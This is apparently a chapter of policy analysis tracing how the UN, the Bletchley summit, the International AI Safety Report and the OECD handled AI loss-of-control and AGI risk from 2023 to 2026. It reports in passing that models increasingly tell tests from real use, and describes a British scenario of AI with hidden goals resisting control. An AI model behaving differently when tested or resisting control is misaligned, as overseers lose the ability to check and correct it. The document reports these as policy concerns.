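The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. The United Kingdom made it one of the signature events of its presidency that month, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The UK was also planning an international summit on AI safety for the autumn, so it had a reason to want governments to discuss the subject. Its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the meeting and mentioned the planned summit in his statement.

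In the UN Security Council's verbatim record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), Guterres argued that the UN Charter's mention of succeeding generations gave the organisation "a clear mandate" to bring people together on long-term global risks, including AI. However, no resolution had asked him to work on existential risk from AI. He welcomed some governments' calls for a new UN entity. His models were the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets safety standards for flying, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science. As a first step, he was convening an advisory board that would report by the end of the year.

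Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke next. His company's chief executive had signed the extinction statement, but Clark did not mention extinction. He talked about the misuse of AI, such as to make biological weapons, and about its unpredictability, comparing AI developers to people who build engines without understanding combustion. He wanted governments to learn how to test AI systems, a proposal that delegates could have taken to their ministries that week, and pointed out that there were no agreed standards for this testing.

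Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, was the briefer who raised the long-range question, saying that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction. He argued that people had not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, and that finding one might take decades. He suggested a Council working group on near-term and long-term challenges. The executive from California did not mention extinction, although critics often portray worry about it as a preoccupation of Silicon Valley.

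Among the governments, Mozambique came closest to a policy on existential risk. Its deputy foreign minister proposed adopting an intergovernmental treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI posed such a risk. The condition is reasonable, but it faces the evidence dilemma, because waiting for credible evidence could leave too little time to act.

Other speakers mostly connected AI to concerns they already had. China's ambassador listed data privacy, false information, inequality, jobs and terrorist misuse. Global News' *UN Security Council holds 1st meeting on AI* (2023) reports that he also said AI should not become a "runaway horse", and that the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Japan's minister wanted AI to respect democratic values and recommended dealing with it "instead of worrying". The United Arab Emirates warned against waiting for a crisis, but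 also against rules so strict that they would hold back emerging economies.

The meeting counts as a mention on the scale of uptake, but it gave Guterres a chance to tell the Security Council, the UN's most powerful organ, about a body he could set up without its permission.

### Bletchley, and why the subject moved so fast

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. As host, it could choose the guests and the subject, which no government can do at the UN. The participants adopted the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to particular safety risks from the most capable, or "frontier", AI systems, including misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity. The declaration also recognises wider effects on human rights, fairness and privacy.

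A small meeting could agree on such a text quickly, but most countries were absent. The UN advisory body later compared seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration. Seven wealthy countries had joined all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none.

Kingdon's idea of a policy window explains much of the speed. ChatGPT and the extinction statement gave officials a problem they recognised. At least one proposal was ready, because Guterres's staff had suggested an advisory body on AI in a 2020 plan for digital cooperation. The British government supplied political will and happened to hold the Council's rotating presidency in July. But the window opened without an accident, which an unseen risk would normally need. Haas had allowed for this when he wrote that a finding in the news could itself be the shock, although the news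 in 2023 was more a change in who was speaking about the risk than a new finding.

The argument was old, but officials could not easily dismiss it as science fiction when the heads of the companies made it, and newspapers reported it widely. As Carpenter would expect, the standing of those who took up the issue mattered a great deal. But the companies were unusual gatekeepers because they were also building the systems they warned about.

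### The advisory body and its members

Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI in late October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley summit. Its terms of reference required little from member states. Guterres chose the members himself, a small secretariat in his technology envoy's office supported the body, and donors paid for it outside the UN's regular budget.

The UN Secretary-General chose the members of the High-level Advisory Body on AI from government nominations and a public call in August. Slides from the body's *Governing AI for Humanity* give more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries, while *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* gives over 2,000 nominations. The body's terms called for 38 members and a secretary, balanced by gender, age, region and expertise. The 39 people he appointed came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity,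 so they did not need a ministry or employer to approve what they wrote.

The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, who had overseen digital policy in the Spanish government, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. The advocates for long-range concerns included Jaan Tallinn, who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark, and Yi Zeng, who had just spoken about extinction in the Security Council. Other members, such as Abeba Birhane, a researcher on bias in AI training data, were better known for their work on present harms. With such a mixed membership, the body was likely to settle on what everyone could accept, and it described its final report as a "majority consensus" that no member had to endorse in full.

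The interim report, published in December 2023, identified a "global governance deficit" and set out five principles, including that governance should be inclusive, serve the public interest and rest on the UN Charter and human rights law. The members first considered what functions international governance might have to perform and left the choice of institutions for later.

The members also proposed classifying AI risks by who is vulnerable to them. This directs attention to children, minorities or countries without computing power, whose problems officials can investigate. It is less suited to the risk of people losing control of advanced AI systems, which could harm everyone. The classification in the final report covers risks from manipulation and discrimination to energy use, but has no separate entry for loss of control. The closest entries are autonomous weapons and a loss of human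 autonomy, which the members put among risks to individuals.

### What 348 experts feared

The body asked the technology envoy's office to survey experts on AI risks, which it did from 13 to 25 May 2024. The office invited people from its own network and the advisory body's, then sought more respondents, partly through referrals, in regions that such exercises often neglect. 348 experts from 68 countries answered. Half of them were nationals of countries in the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States and Australia. The respondents were not a random sample, so the percentages describe only them and not AI experts in general.

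Respondents used a scale from one ("not concerned") to five ("very concerned") to rate their concern that AI harms in 14 example areas would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, reports that 78 per cent were concerned or very concerned about damage to information integrity, such as disinformation, the highest share for any area. Next came use of AI by states in armed conflict (75 per cent), unequal control over AI (74 per cent) and malicious use by criminals and other non-state actors (72 per cent).

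The area closest to loss of control was "unintended autonomous actions by AI systems", with examples that included people losing control of autonomous agents and agents deceiving people. Fewer than half the experts were concerned or very concerned about it. The only other area below half was unintended interactions among several AI systems, such as a crash caused by trading programs.

An 18-month horizon almost guarantees such a ranking. An expert convinced that AI could escape human control in ten years would have had good reason to choose a low number. The wording also favoured harms that already existed in 2024 and could easily spread, and respondents did not rate how bad each harm would be at its worst. The survey therefore shows what these experts expected by the end of 2025, but it is poor evidence that they considered loss of control less important than disinformation.

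Respondents from outside the Western group were more concerned about unintended autonomous actions than those inside it, with average ratings of 3.28 and 2.95. This was one of the largest gaps in the survey, although respondents from outside the group were also more concerned about most other areas. The result is surprising because diplomats sometimes assume that only rich countries are in a position to worry about AI escaping control.

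### The final report and the Global Digital Compact

The body's other consultations had a similar emphasis. It held 18 "deep dives", expert discussions with more than 500 participants in total. The subjects included education, children, agriculture, faith, gender, health and the future of work. Three sessions covered peace and security, and one covered open-source AI and the direction of the technology, but none was devoted to losing control of advanced AI.

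The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI released its final report on 19 September 2024 (United Nations, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals*, 2024). The members wrote that they had focused on near-term opportunities and risks. They mentioned meeting people who feared extinction, citing the extinction statement in a footnote, and said they did not know whether a utopian or dystopian future was more likely. They neither endorsed nor rejected the warning, which Guterres had said fifteen months earlier should be taken seriously.

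Loss of control still appeared near the end, in a discussion of whether the world needs an international AI agency. The terms of reference had invited proposals for one, and Guterres had spoken warmly of the idea, but the members did not recommend it "currently". They listed developments that might change their answer, including the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence, which they did not see in existing AI. They also conceded that waiting for a threat to emerge could mean responding too late, and suggested that a scientific panel commission research on the question and keep watch.

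This made the long-range question a condition for future action, but set no deadline or measurable threshold and made no one responsible for deciding when the condition had been met. The passage still gave advocates something to quote later, which the UN had not offered before.

The seven formal recommendations dealt with nearer-term issues. Three days after the report's release, heads of state adopted by consensus the Global Digital Compact, which Guterres had proposed in 2021. That left governments too little time to negotiate over the final report, but the body had published an interim report nine months earlier and had since briefed member states several times. Most of the body's recommendations have a counterpart in the Compact, usually a weaker one.

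| Subject | What the advisory body recommended | What governments agreed in the Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Annual reports on AI capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, and extra reports on new risks | A panel to assess impacts, risks and opportunities, with its terms left to later negotiations |
| Policy dialogue | Meetings twice a year, where states could also share serious AI incidents | A global dialogue alongside existing UN meetings, at no fixed interval |
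| Standards | An exchange to register, debate and compare AI standards | An appeal to standards bodies to work together |
| Training and skills | A network of UN-affiliated centres | General commitments to partnerships and capacity-building |
| Money | A global fund for AI | A request that the Secretary-General develop options for voluntary financing |
| Data | A global framework for AI training data | A working group on data governance in general |
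| UN office | An AI office reporting to the Secretary-General | A request for a proposal on an office for digital matters more widely |

The first two changes mattered most to people concerned about where AI was heading. The advisory body wanted its panel to survey what AI systems could do, but the Compact's wording put more emphasis on impacts. A forum in which governments reported serious incidents might have provided early evidence of systems acting outside human direction, but the Compact did not make such reporting part of the dialogue. Governments did promise to assess the "future directions and implications" of AI systems, a phrase broad enough to cover AGI, though it does not oblige anyone to study it.

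Governments had now committed to creating the panel, which would give AI a standing body. The question of whether people could lose control of AI was much lower on the agenda. An advisory report had covered it in a passage, and the panel's members could choose to include it in their work.

### The International AI Safety Report

Meanwhile, the governments at Bletchley had opened a second route by commissioning a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI and asking Bengio to chair it. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio wrote that 30 countries and representatives of the EU and the UN had mandated the report, and that the IPCC had inspired it. Like the IPCC's reports, it was to assess existing research, but governments would not have to approve it line by line, as they do the IPCC's summaries for policymakers.

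Governments did not get that power over Bengio's report. They nominated an expert panel, which advised on drafts, and the writers decided what to change. Bengio presented the interim edition at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its 75 contributing experts "collectively had full discretion" over the content, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). In return, the writers made no policy recommendations, as the governments had requested, so a government could welcome the report without agreeing to act on it.

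The interim edition covered risks from bias and disinformation to economic disruption and loss of control. It acknowledged where scientists disagreed, and said that progress might plateau at any moment or accelerate if AI began to speed up AI research. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before a summit in Paris.

More than 100 experts guided Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) on the second full edition. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including the UN, the OECD and the EU, nominated members to the expert panel. The published list of nominators includes China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writing team again had full discretion.

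The report also narrowed its subject to "emerging risks", meaning risks from the most capable systems. Loss of control has its own section, alongside sections on cyberattacks, biological weapons and the labour market. Another section covers possible capabilities by 2030, drawing on scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. Bengio and colleagues reported that testing models before release had become less reliable because models more often distinguished tests from real use. Officials can discuss this finding as a concrete problem of control, since a test is of limited use if the system behaves differently during it.

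The safety report kept much more of the long-range question than the advisory body did, although some of the same people worked on both. Alondra Nelson and Marietje Schaake, for instance, belonged to the advisory body and later served as senior advisers to the report's 2026 edition. The difference probably has more to do with what each group was asked to do than with who was in it. The governments at Bletchley, a meeting about the safety of frontier AI, asked for a report on that subject. Guterres asked the advisory body to cover AI governance as a whole, and most UN members lack computing power, data and trained staff.

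The UN and the OECD nominated people to the safety report's panel, but they did not commission the report. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec, provided its secretariat. UN and OECD staff can therefore cite its pages on loss of control without having to defend them, and they can also ignore them.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

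Many critics in 2023 shared Guterres's worry about distraction. That June, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis of the debate, cites it among several similar pieces.

Some critics suspected the companies' motives. An essay in Flux asked "why Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggested that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat required "far less sacrifice" from AI developers than addressing immediate harms. It also said there was no obvious path from existing models to AI with hostile intentions. The suspicion about motives is plausible, but the warning could be true whatever the companies' motives, and the suspicion is hard to apply to the many signatories who worked at universities and sold no AI.

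Critics also disagree about what a focus on long-range AI risk harms. Some think frightening stories about the future make people care less about biased software or false information. Others worry that institutions might devote committee time, research money and regulators' staff to hypothetical dangers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues on the second concern. They argue that influential governance agendas can leave a "visibility gap" around documented social, political, economic and environmental harms.

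In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives distract people from those harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who lived in the United States and the United Kingdom, according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities. They registered their plans in advance, so they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits, and then said how concerned they were about various AI risks.

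Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophic risks but did not reduce concern about present harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate risks than about existential ones. Hoes, who was not promoting the extinction warning, called it "sci-fi doom" in an announcement of the result quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. She concluded in the University of Zurich's press release that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

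This is good evidence against the distraction claim for individual members of the public, at least over a short time. Participants read a few headlines and answered soon afterwards, whereas the critics feared the effect of months of coverage. Survey respondents can also give every risk the highest rating, but a UN committee doesn't have time to discuss every risk.

The study therefore provides some evidence about diplomats as individuals, but little about how diplomacy works. A delegate who heard Yi Zeng speak about extinction probably did not become indifferent to disinformation. But that delegate follows instructions from their government, works in a small mission and has to choose which meetings to attend. The experiments did not measure any of this. To test the claim about institutions, a researcher would have to compare how organisations divided staff time, meetings and money before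 and after the warnings of 2023.

The UN's record is crude evidence against the critics' claim that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms. The extinction statement helped get AI onto the agenda, and Guterres's advisers spent the following year mainly on near-term matters such as inequality, data, skills and human rights.

The International AI Safety Report fits the critics' account better. Its 2025 edition covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition does not. Bengio and colleagues said they wanted to complement other efforts, including the UN's new scientific panel. If the panel covers those subjects thoroughly, governments will lose little from the change.

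## The OECD: from principles to scenarios, 2019 to 2026

In May 2019, four years before the Security Council first met on AI, the governments on the OECD's Council adopted a Recommendation on AI, known as the AI Principles. The OECD calls them the first intergovernmental standard to promote innovative and trustworthy AI. Under the Principles, AI should benefit people, respect their rights, and be transparent, safe and accountable. The Recommendation counts as a decision on the scale of uptake.

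The decision concerned AI systems that members already had or could soon expect. Under the safety principle, a system should work properly throughout its life, even when somebody misuses it. The members did not ask how capable AI might become or what to do if people could no longer correct it. They came closer to the second question in May 2024, when they added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that behaves in unwanted ways. But they treated shutdown as something a responsible developer provides, and did not mention that a system might resist it.

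By then OECD staff were already asking outside experts about AGI and loss of control, though in a format that committed no government to anything.

### An expert group and its survey

The OECD announced an Expert Group on AI Futures in July 2023, the same month as the Security Council's meeting. The secretariat's Strategic Foresight Unit and its OECD.AI Policy Observatory, which supports governments on AI policy, organise the group. Their earlier events included a small meeting on emerging risks from possible future AI, and a session on milestones in AI development and the OECD's role.

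The group has three co-chairs. Stuart Russell, who compared AI developers to King Midas in Geneva in 2017, had long been known for arguing that people could lose control of advanced AI. Francesca Rossi leads IBM's work on AI ethics, and Michael Schönstein heads digital policy in the German chancellery. By June 2024 more than 65 experts had joined. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so the OECD's summaries rarely attribute an opinion to anyone.

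In its first year the group mainly worked on a survey of its own members. OECD staff drafted a list of possible future benefits, risks and policy responses from research and earlier discussions, and members suggested changes. This produced 131 items (43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions), according to the OECD's summary of the September 2023 meeting. Members began answering the survey in August 2023. This is a sensible use of specialists, but because members both shaped the questions and answered them, the results are the opinion of one group, not of AI experts generally.

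Members scored each item from 0 to 10 on importance and actionability. Importance meant how much governments should focus on the item, given both the size and the probability of its possible impact. Actionability meant how much difference a group of like-minded countries could make over the next 10 to 20 years, assuming the political will existed. Staff also calculated how much members disagreed about each item.

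This horizon suited long-range questions far better than the 18-month horizon in the UN advisory body's survey the following year. The importance score was less helpful because it combined severity with likelihood. A member who thought loss of control catastrophic but unlikely could give it the same 6 as a member who thought it likely but manageable. The actionability score did not account for a single government's ability to block a proposal, which is usually the main obstacle at the OECD.

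Staff then sorted the items into four groups and later softened the groups' names. They changed "low-hanging fruit", the name for important items that governments could readily act on, to "policy opportunities". They changed "not worth it", the name for items that scored low on both importance and actionability, to "not high priority". Some members worried that readers would take low actionability to mean low priority, when it meant only that action was difficult. The secretariat promised to make this clear.

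However, the next step in the analysis had much the same effect as the misreading. Hamish Hobbs, of the Strategic Foresight Unit, presented a list of desirable and undesirable futures to the meeting. He had drawn it only from items that were both in the most important 20 per cent and in the top half of the actionability scale. This excluded any danger that members considered grave but very hard to prevent. The undesirable futures included a lack of governance of high-risk models, frequent misuse, a race to the bottom on safety and harmful concentrations of power. They did not include people losing control of AI systems, although one of them, a lack of technical tools for safe AI, is close to it.

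Members also disagreed about what the group was for. One wanted governments to prioritise AI's broad effects on society over AI safety, partly because countries in the global South had different needs. Another replied that safety work was a step towards enabling governments to regulate at all. Some suspected that respondents had favoured subjects they already understood, and gave AI safety as an example. If they were right, the survey may have overstated support for safety work, even as the filter removed some of the hardest problems.

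### The argument over AGI

By June 2024 the group had a slightly shorter list of 38 risks, 21 benefits and 66 policy options, and a draft report that cut each category to ten. The draft was to go to the experts for comments and then to the Working Party on AI Governance, where national officials sit. The group met that month directly after two days of working party meetings, and the working party's delegates could stay and take part.

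AGI came up throughout the discussion, according to the OECD's summary. Several experts asked how governments should prepare if it arrived by 2027, as some company leaders predicted. They wanted a separate workstream on scenarios, including ones in which people struggled to keep control. Others thought AGI already received too much attention, or that large companies promoted the subject to attract funding. Members also disagreed about whether AGI was a coherent concept. One suggested studying "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities improve dramatically and the rest stay the same.

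The co-chairs and the secretariat had come prepared for such disputes. They proposed formal OECD publications for matters on which experts agreed and members' full support would add most, and blog posts or working papers for exploratory material, which could then appear faster. They also suggested that the group set out both sides of the debate about loss of control so that policymakers could understand it.

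This division of labour probably explains why the OECD's later scenarios for AGI appeared in a working paper.

### Ten benefits, ten risks and ten policies

In November 2024 the OECD published *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, the report that the experts had seen in draft. It lists ten risks, ten benefits and ten policy imperatives as priorities, and reviews what governments were already doing about them. The table follows the order in *AI's potential futures*, an OECD summary for general readers. Entries in the same row share only their position in that order.

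| | Benefits | Risks | Policy priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faster scientific progress | More sophisticated cyberattacks | Clearer rules, especially on liability |
| 2 | Economic growth and productivity | Manipulation and disinformation | Limits or bans on harmful uses ("red lines") |
| 3 | Less poverty and inequality | Races between companies or countries | Disclosure of how developers build and test systems |
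| 4 | Help with global problems such as climate change | Misaligned objectives | Risk management throughout a system's life |
| 5 | Better decisions and forecasts | Excessive concentration of power | Action against competitive races |
| 6 | Better information | Disasters in critical systems | Investment in AI safety research |
| 7 | Better healthcare and education | Invasive surveillance | Preparing workers for disruption |
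| 8 | Better jobs | Governments unable to keep up | Stronger civil society |
| 9 | Empowered citizens | Systems that nobody can explain or answer for | Preventing excessive concentration of power |
| 10 | More accountable institutions | Greater inequality | Policies aimed at specific benefits |

People worried about long-term AI risk would welcome several of these. International organisations had rarely told governments that competition between AI developers was itself a danger, or that safety research deserved public money. But loss of control has no entry of its own. The nearest is "misaligned objectives", which the OECD illustrates with a program that learns from past hiring decisions and repeats the discrimination in them. The summary adds that more autonomous systems could cause worse harm, "including possible catastrophic consequences", but an official could accept the whole entry while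 thinking only about recruitment software.

AGI had divided the experts in June, but the summary for general readers names it only once, as a benefit. Its estimates of AI's contribution to world output range from 1–7 per cent by 2033 to a speculative tenfold increase over some decades if developers create AGI.

### Nine scores in place of one definition

Fifteen months later, on 3 February 2026, the OECD published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes four scenarios, from a standstill to systems that broadly surpass human abilities, with a separate one for AI that equals people at nearly everything. The lead author was the official who had presented the desirable and undesirable futures to the expert group in 2023.

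Its foundation is a set of measures that the OECD had released in mid-2025, the AI Capability Indicators. AI researchers, psychologists and other specialists developed them, and the OECD still labels them a beta version. They compare AI with people in nine areas:

- language;
- social interaction;
- problem solving;
- creativity;
- metacognition and critical thinking, which includes monitoring one's own reasoning;
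- knowledge, learning and memory;
- vision;
- physical manipulation;
- robotic intelligence, meaning the ability to act independently in a natural environment.

Each area has five levels, and level 5 is roughly human performance. As of late 2024, the best systems scored 3 in language, creativity, knowledge and vision, and 2 in the other areas.

AGI had been hard to discuss at the 2024 meeting because there was no agreed definition, and the indicators helped with this. Hobbs and colleagues could describe one version of AGI as a system that scores 5 in all nine areas, and delegates who disliked the term could discuss the nine scores separately. But the indicators were slow to update. The scores were already more than a year old when the paper appeared, and Hobbs and colleagues used them as the starting point for 2025.

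### Four scenarios for 2030

The scenarios differ mainly in how fast the best AI systems improve after 2025. To make them concrete, Hobbs and colleagues estimated the longest task that the best systems of mid-2030 could finish in at least half of their attempts. They measured length by the time a human expert would need. Their estimates extend data from METR, a US non-profit that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks.

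| | Progress stalls | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in task length | Stops at double the 2025 level | Each doubling takes 30% longer | Doubles at the existing rate | Each doubling comes 10% faster |
| Coding task in mid-2030 | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | More than a month |
| Indicator scores | 2 to 3 | 2 to 4 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 |
| What people still do | Give detailed prompts and check the results | Define tasks and review important decisions | Set the direction and limits | Collaborate where necessary |
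| Historical comparison | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s | Moore's law for computer chips | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

These numbers look more exact than they are. The paper describes the 2030 indicator scores as hypothetical, and it gives the task length for scientific reasoning as "more than a month" if progress slows but only "1 month" if it continues, presumably by mistake.

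Each scenario has two variations, in which some abilities advance faster or slower than others. "Forgetful AI", for example, is creative and good at multi-step tasks but cannot retain what it learns at work. This is close to the "mediocre futures" that an expert had asked for. The two variations of the fastest scenario are AGI and superintelligence, which the paper presents as speculative. The paper suggests that superintelligence could come from further breakthroughs by human researchers, more research by AI systems themselves, or more data and computing power.

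Hobbs and colleagues give reasons for and against each scenario. The case for continued progress rests largely on computing power. The amount that developers use to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. Projections suggest this growth could continue until 2030, which would allow training runs 10,000 times the size of the one for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Such a run might need 6 gigawatts of electricity, compared with the roughly 20 that all data centres in the United States draw now. The case also rests on better methods, which halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

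AI progress could slow because extra computing power may improve models less than it used to. Developers now also train models to reason step by step, but this works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. The gains may not carry over to messier work. Investors could also lose patience if customers do not pay enough for the improvements.

Whether progress accelerates depends heavily on how much AI can speed up AI research. Studies of AI's effect on programming disagreed. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, programmers with AI assistants completed 26 per cent more tasks. In another trial, experienced developers were about 20 per cent slower with AI tools on work they knew well, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

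Nine experts also gave interviews for the paper, among them Russell, Yoshua Bengio, the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro and a researcher from Britain's AI Security Institute. The Expert Group on AI Futures reviewed the scenarios afterwards. Nine people are too few to represent expert opinion, and at least two were already known for their warnings about advanced AI. But most of the questions were about what systems would and would not be able to do, and the answers included doubts that AI would match people even within several decades.

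The paper focuses on AI's capabilities and covers their consequences only briefly. In the fastest scenario, AI systems work towards broad strategic goals and revise them as circumstances change. The description does not consider whether people could stop such a system if they disliked the goals it had settled on. The OECD had now described in some detail how capable AI may become, which is half of the long-range question.

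### How the authors treated likelihood

Hobbs and colleagues gave no probabilities for the four scenarios. They wrote that the evidence was insufficient to discount any of them or their variations, and that policymakers should consider them all. Earlier, in 2024, the OECD's foresight unit was preparing an experimental exercise with the forecasting company Hypermind, in which AI experts and people with a good record of predicting events would estimate the probabilities of various AI developments.

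The scenario paper does contain a hint about likelihood. Asked what they expected in 2030, the experts gave answers that matched the two middle scenarios, "progress slows" and "progress continues". All of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible, and some thought even superintelligence by 2030 was possible. These views appear near the end of the main text but not in the executive summary, so a minister who read only the summary would find four plausible futures and no reason to think one more likely than another.

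Leaving out probabilities is defensible when experts have so little confidence in their own forecasts. But "plausible" could mean a one-in-three chance or a one-in-fifty chance, and governments prepare differently for these, so readers can't tell from the paper how urgent the fastest scenario is.

The document carries the usual working-paper notice that it does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members. Nine delegations commented on the draft: Brazil, Greece, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Slovenia, Spain, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Several of these countries are not members of the OECD but belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which has joined its work on AI with the OECD's. The United States is not on the list. Commenting on a draft does not commit a government to the result, so the paper's existence does not mean that any country has accepted that human-level AI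 by 2030 is plausible.

### Progress since October 2025

The OECD paper is based on information available up to October 2025. In its stalling scenario, AI systems in 2030 can do coding tasks of about four hours, double the paper's baseline for current systems. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a foresight study for the British government, cites METR's figure of about 12 hours for February 2026. The OECD paper came out that same month, so its lowest estimate for 2030 was already out of date.

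The other rates also look cautious. In the "progress continues" scenario, task length doubles every seven months. At that rate, an increase from two hours to twelve, a little more than two and a half doublings, would take about 18 months, but it happened in less than a year. The British study also gives a figure of about 4 minutes for March 2024, which means that task length doubled roughly every three months on average between then and February 2026.

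A trend from two points is crude. METR also revised its set of tasks in January 2026, so the older and newer figures are not strictly comparable, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The figures describe well-defined software tasks at a 50 per cent success rate. They are weak evidence about robots, social skills or learning on the job, where the OECD paper anticipated slower progress. For coding, at least, the early evidence fits the fastest scenario better than the two slowest.

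AI progress could still stall after reaching a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues allowed for this, giving the example of rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau. But the Government Office for Science no longer saw a use for a scenario in which AI in 2030 resembles AI today. Even in its slowest scenario, published four months after the OECD's paper, AI writes nearly all code by 2030.

### Who has used the scenarios

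According to the OECD's web page for *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, the paper contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio chaired. Bengio in turn contributed to the paper as one of the nine experts, and several of the report's writers advised on it. Officials who find the same scenarios in both publications are therefore not seeing two independent assessments.

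The British study is the clearest sign that a government used the OECD paper. It lists the paper among its references, and its reviewers included Rossi and Hobbs, who by then worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. In the fastest scenario of both documents, AI-guided robots "can handle complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments". But the Government Office for Science had developed its first AI scenarios in 2023, so Britain did not get the idea from the OECD. The British government may have influenced the OECD at least as much, through its delegation's comments and the interview with its AI Security Institute.

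The British paper also went further. In its "Take-Off" scenario, AI systems have hidden goals, resist control and have gained significant influence over critical systems. The paper warns that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms" without government intervention. The British government was writing for its own ministries, so it could include loss of control in a scenario without needing other governments to accept the wording.

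The British government's later use of the scenarios shows how easily the question can still change. Thirteen departments and agencies took part in workshops on the scenarios, and the Department of Health and Social Care adapted three of them to test its own plans. The department took highly capable AI for granted, which many advocates would consider a success. In the original study, "security" covered whether AI would remain controllable and how far people would misuse it. The department changed this to whether governance frameworks could manage risk "without constraining competitiveness". That is a reasonable question for a department that buys technology for hospitals, but it is no longer about whether people can control AI.

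On the scale of uptake within the OECD, the scenario paper ranks as a study. The expert group comes closer to a standing body, since it has held at least seven official meetings and has an explicit remit to look ahead, but it depends on staff and committees that also handle many other subjects. The OECD has continued to publish AI papers in the same series, including one on 16 September and another on 7 October 2026, but a working paper does not require any committee to return to its subject.

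### Foresight as a way in

The OECD's experience makes a good case for using foresight to raise long-range questions. A government that considers AGI a marketing term and one that expects it within five years can both approve work on scenarios, because neither has to accept the other's forecast. After the experts failed to agree on AGI in 2024, a formal report could hardly have predicted it, but the OECD was able to include it in a publication as one of eight variations, alongside simple robots and assistants with poor memory.

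Scenarios also let officials use an uncertain claim to check whether an existing policy, such as a ten-year training programme for clerical workers, would still make sense in each future. An official who would dismiss a 10 per cent estimate of AGI by 2030 may still notice that a policy fails in two futures out of four. Scenarios are also the kind of description that Haas thought leaders wanted from experts.

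The main objection to this openness is that it lets everyone avoid a decision. No scenario obliges a government to act, and a finance ministry can plan for "progress slows" because that future is cheapest. Advocates of urgent action can reasonably complain that a danger they consider probable is presented as one possibility among several. Because published scenarios stay fixed until they are revised, they may also make a standstill look as likely as rapid progress after the evidence has changed.

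There is also a risk that foresight replaces the work advocates wanted. An organisation that has published on superintelligence can say it has dealt with the matter, even though its members have not discussed how to detect a loss of control or who would respond.

Governments could reduce these costs by agreeing in advance what would make them act. The British study encourages officials to ask which measurements would show that a particular future is approaching. The OECD already has scores that could serve this purpose. Its members could decide to hold a special meeting on human control once the best AI systems reach level 4 in metacognition and critical thinking. They would have to agree on what counts as evidence that systems had reached that level, but not on when it will happen. The UN advisory body's list of warning signs had no such threshold. However, the OECD would first have to update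 its scores much faster. With a delay of more than a year, as in the scenario paper, the meeting could take place long after systems reached level 4.

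## Campaigns for UN action on AGI and for red lines, 2025 to 2026

While OECD staff were including AGI in their scenarios, other advocates asked the UN General Assembly to address AGI specifically. In September 2024 the Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, and two partner organisations wrote to Philémon Yang, the Assembly's incoming president. Angelica (2024), an adviser to the Millennium Project, reports in *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* that 230 political, business and academic leaders signed the letter. They warned that many unregulated versions of AGI could appear on the internet within ten years, and called for a special session of the Assembly on AGI and a "committee of the willing" to draft a UN convention on AI.

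Yang could not grant the main request himself. Under the UN Charter, the Secretary-General calls a special session when the Security Council or a majority of member states asks for one. The UN has 193 members, so without the Security Council the advocates needed 97 governments to ask for one.

### A council of former presidents

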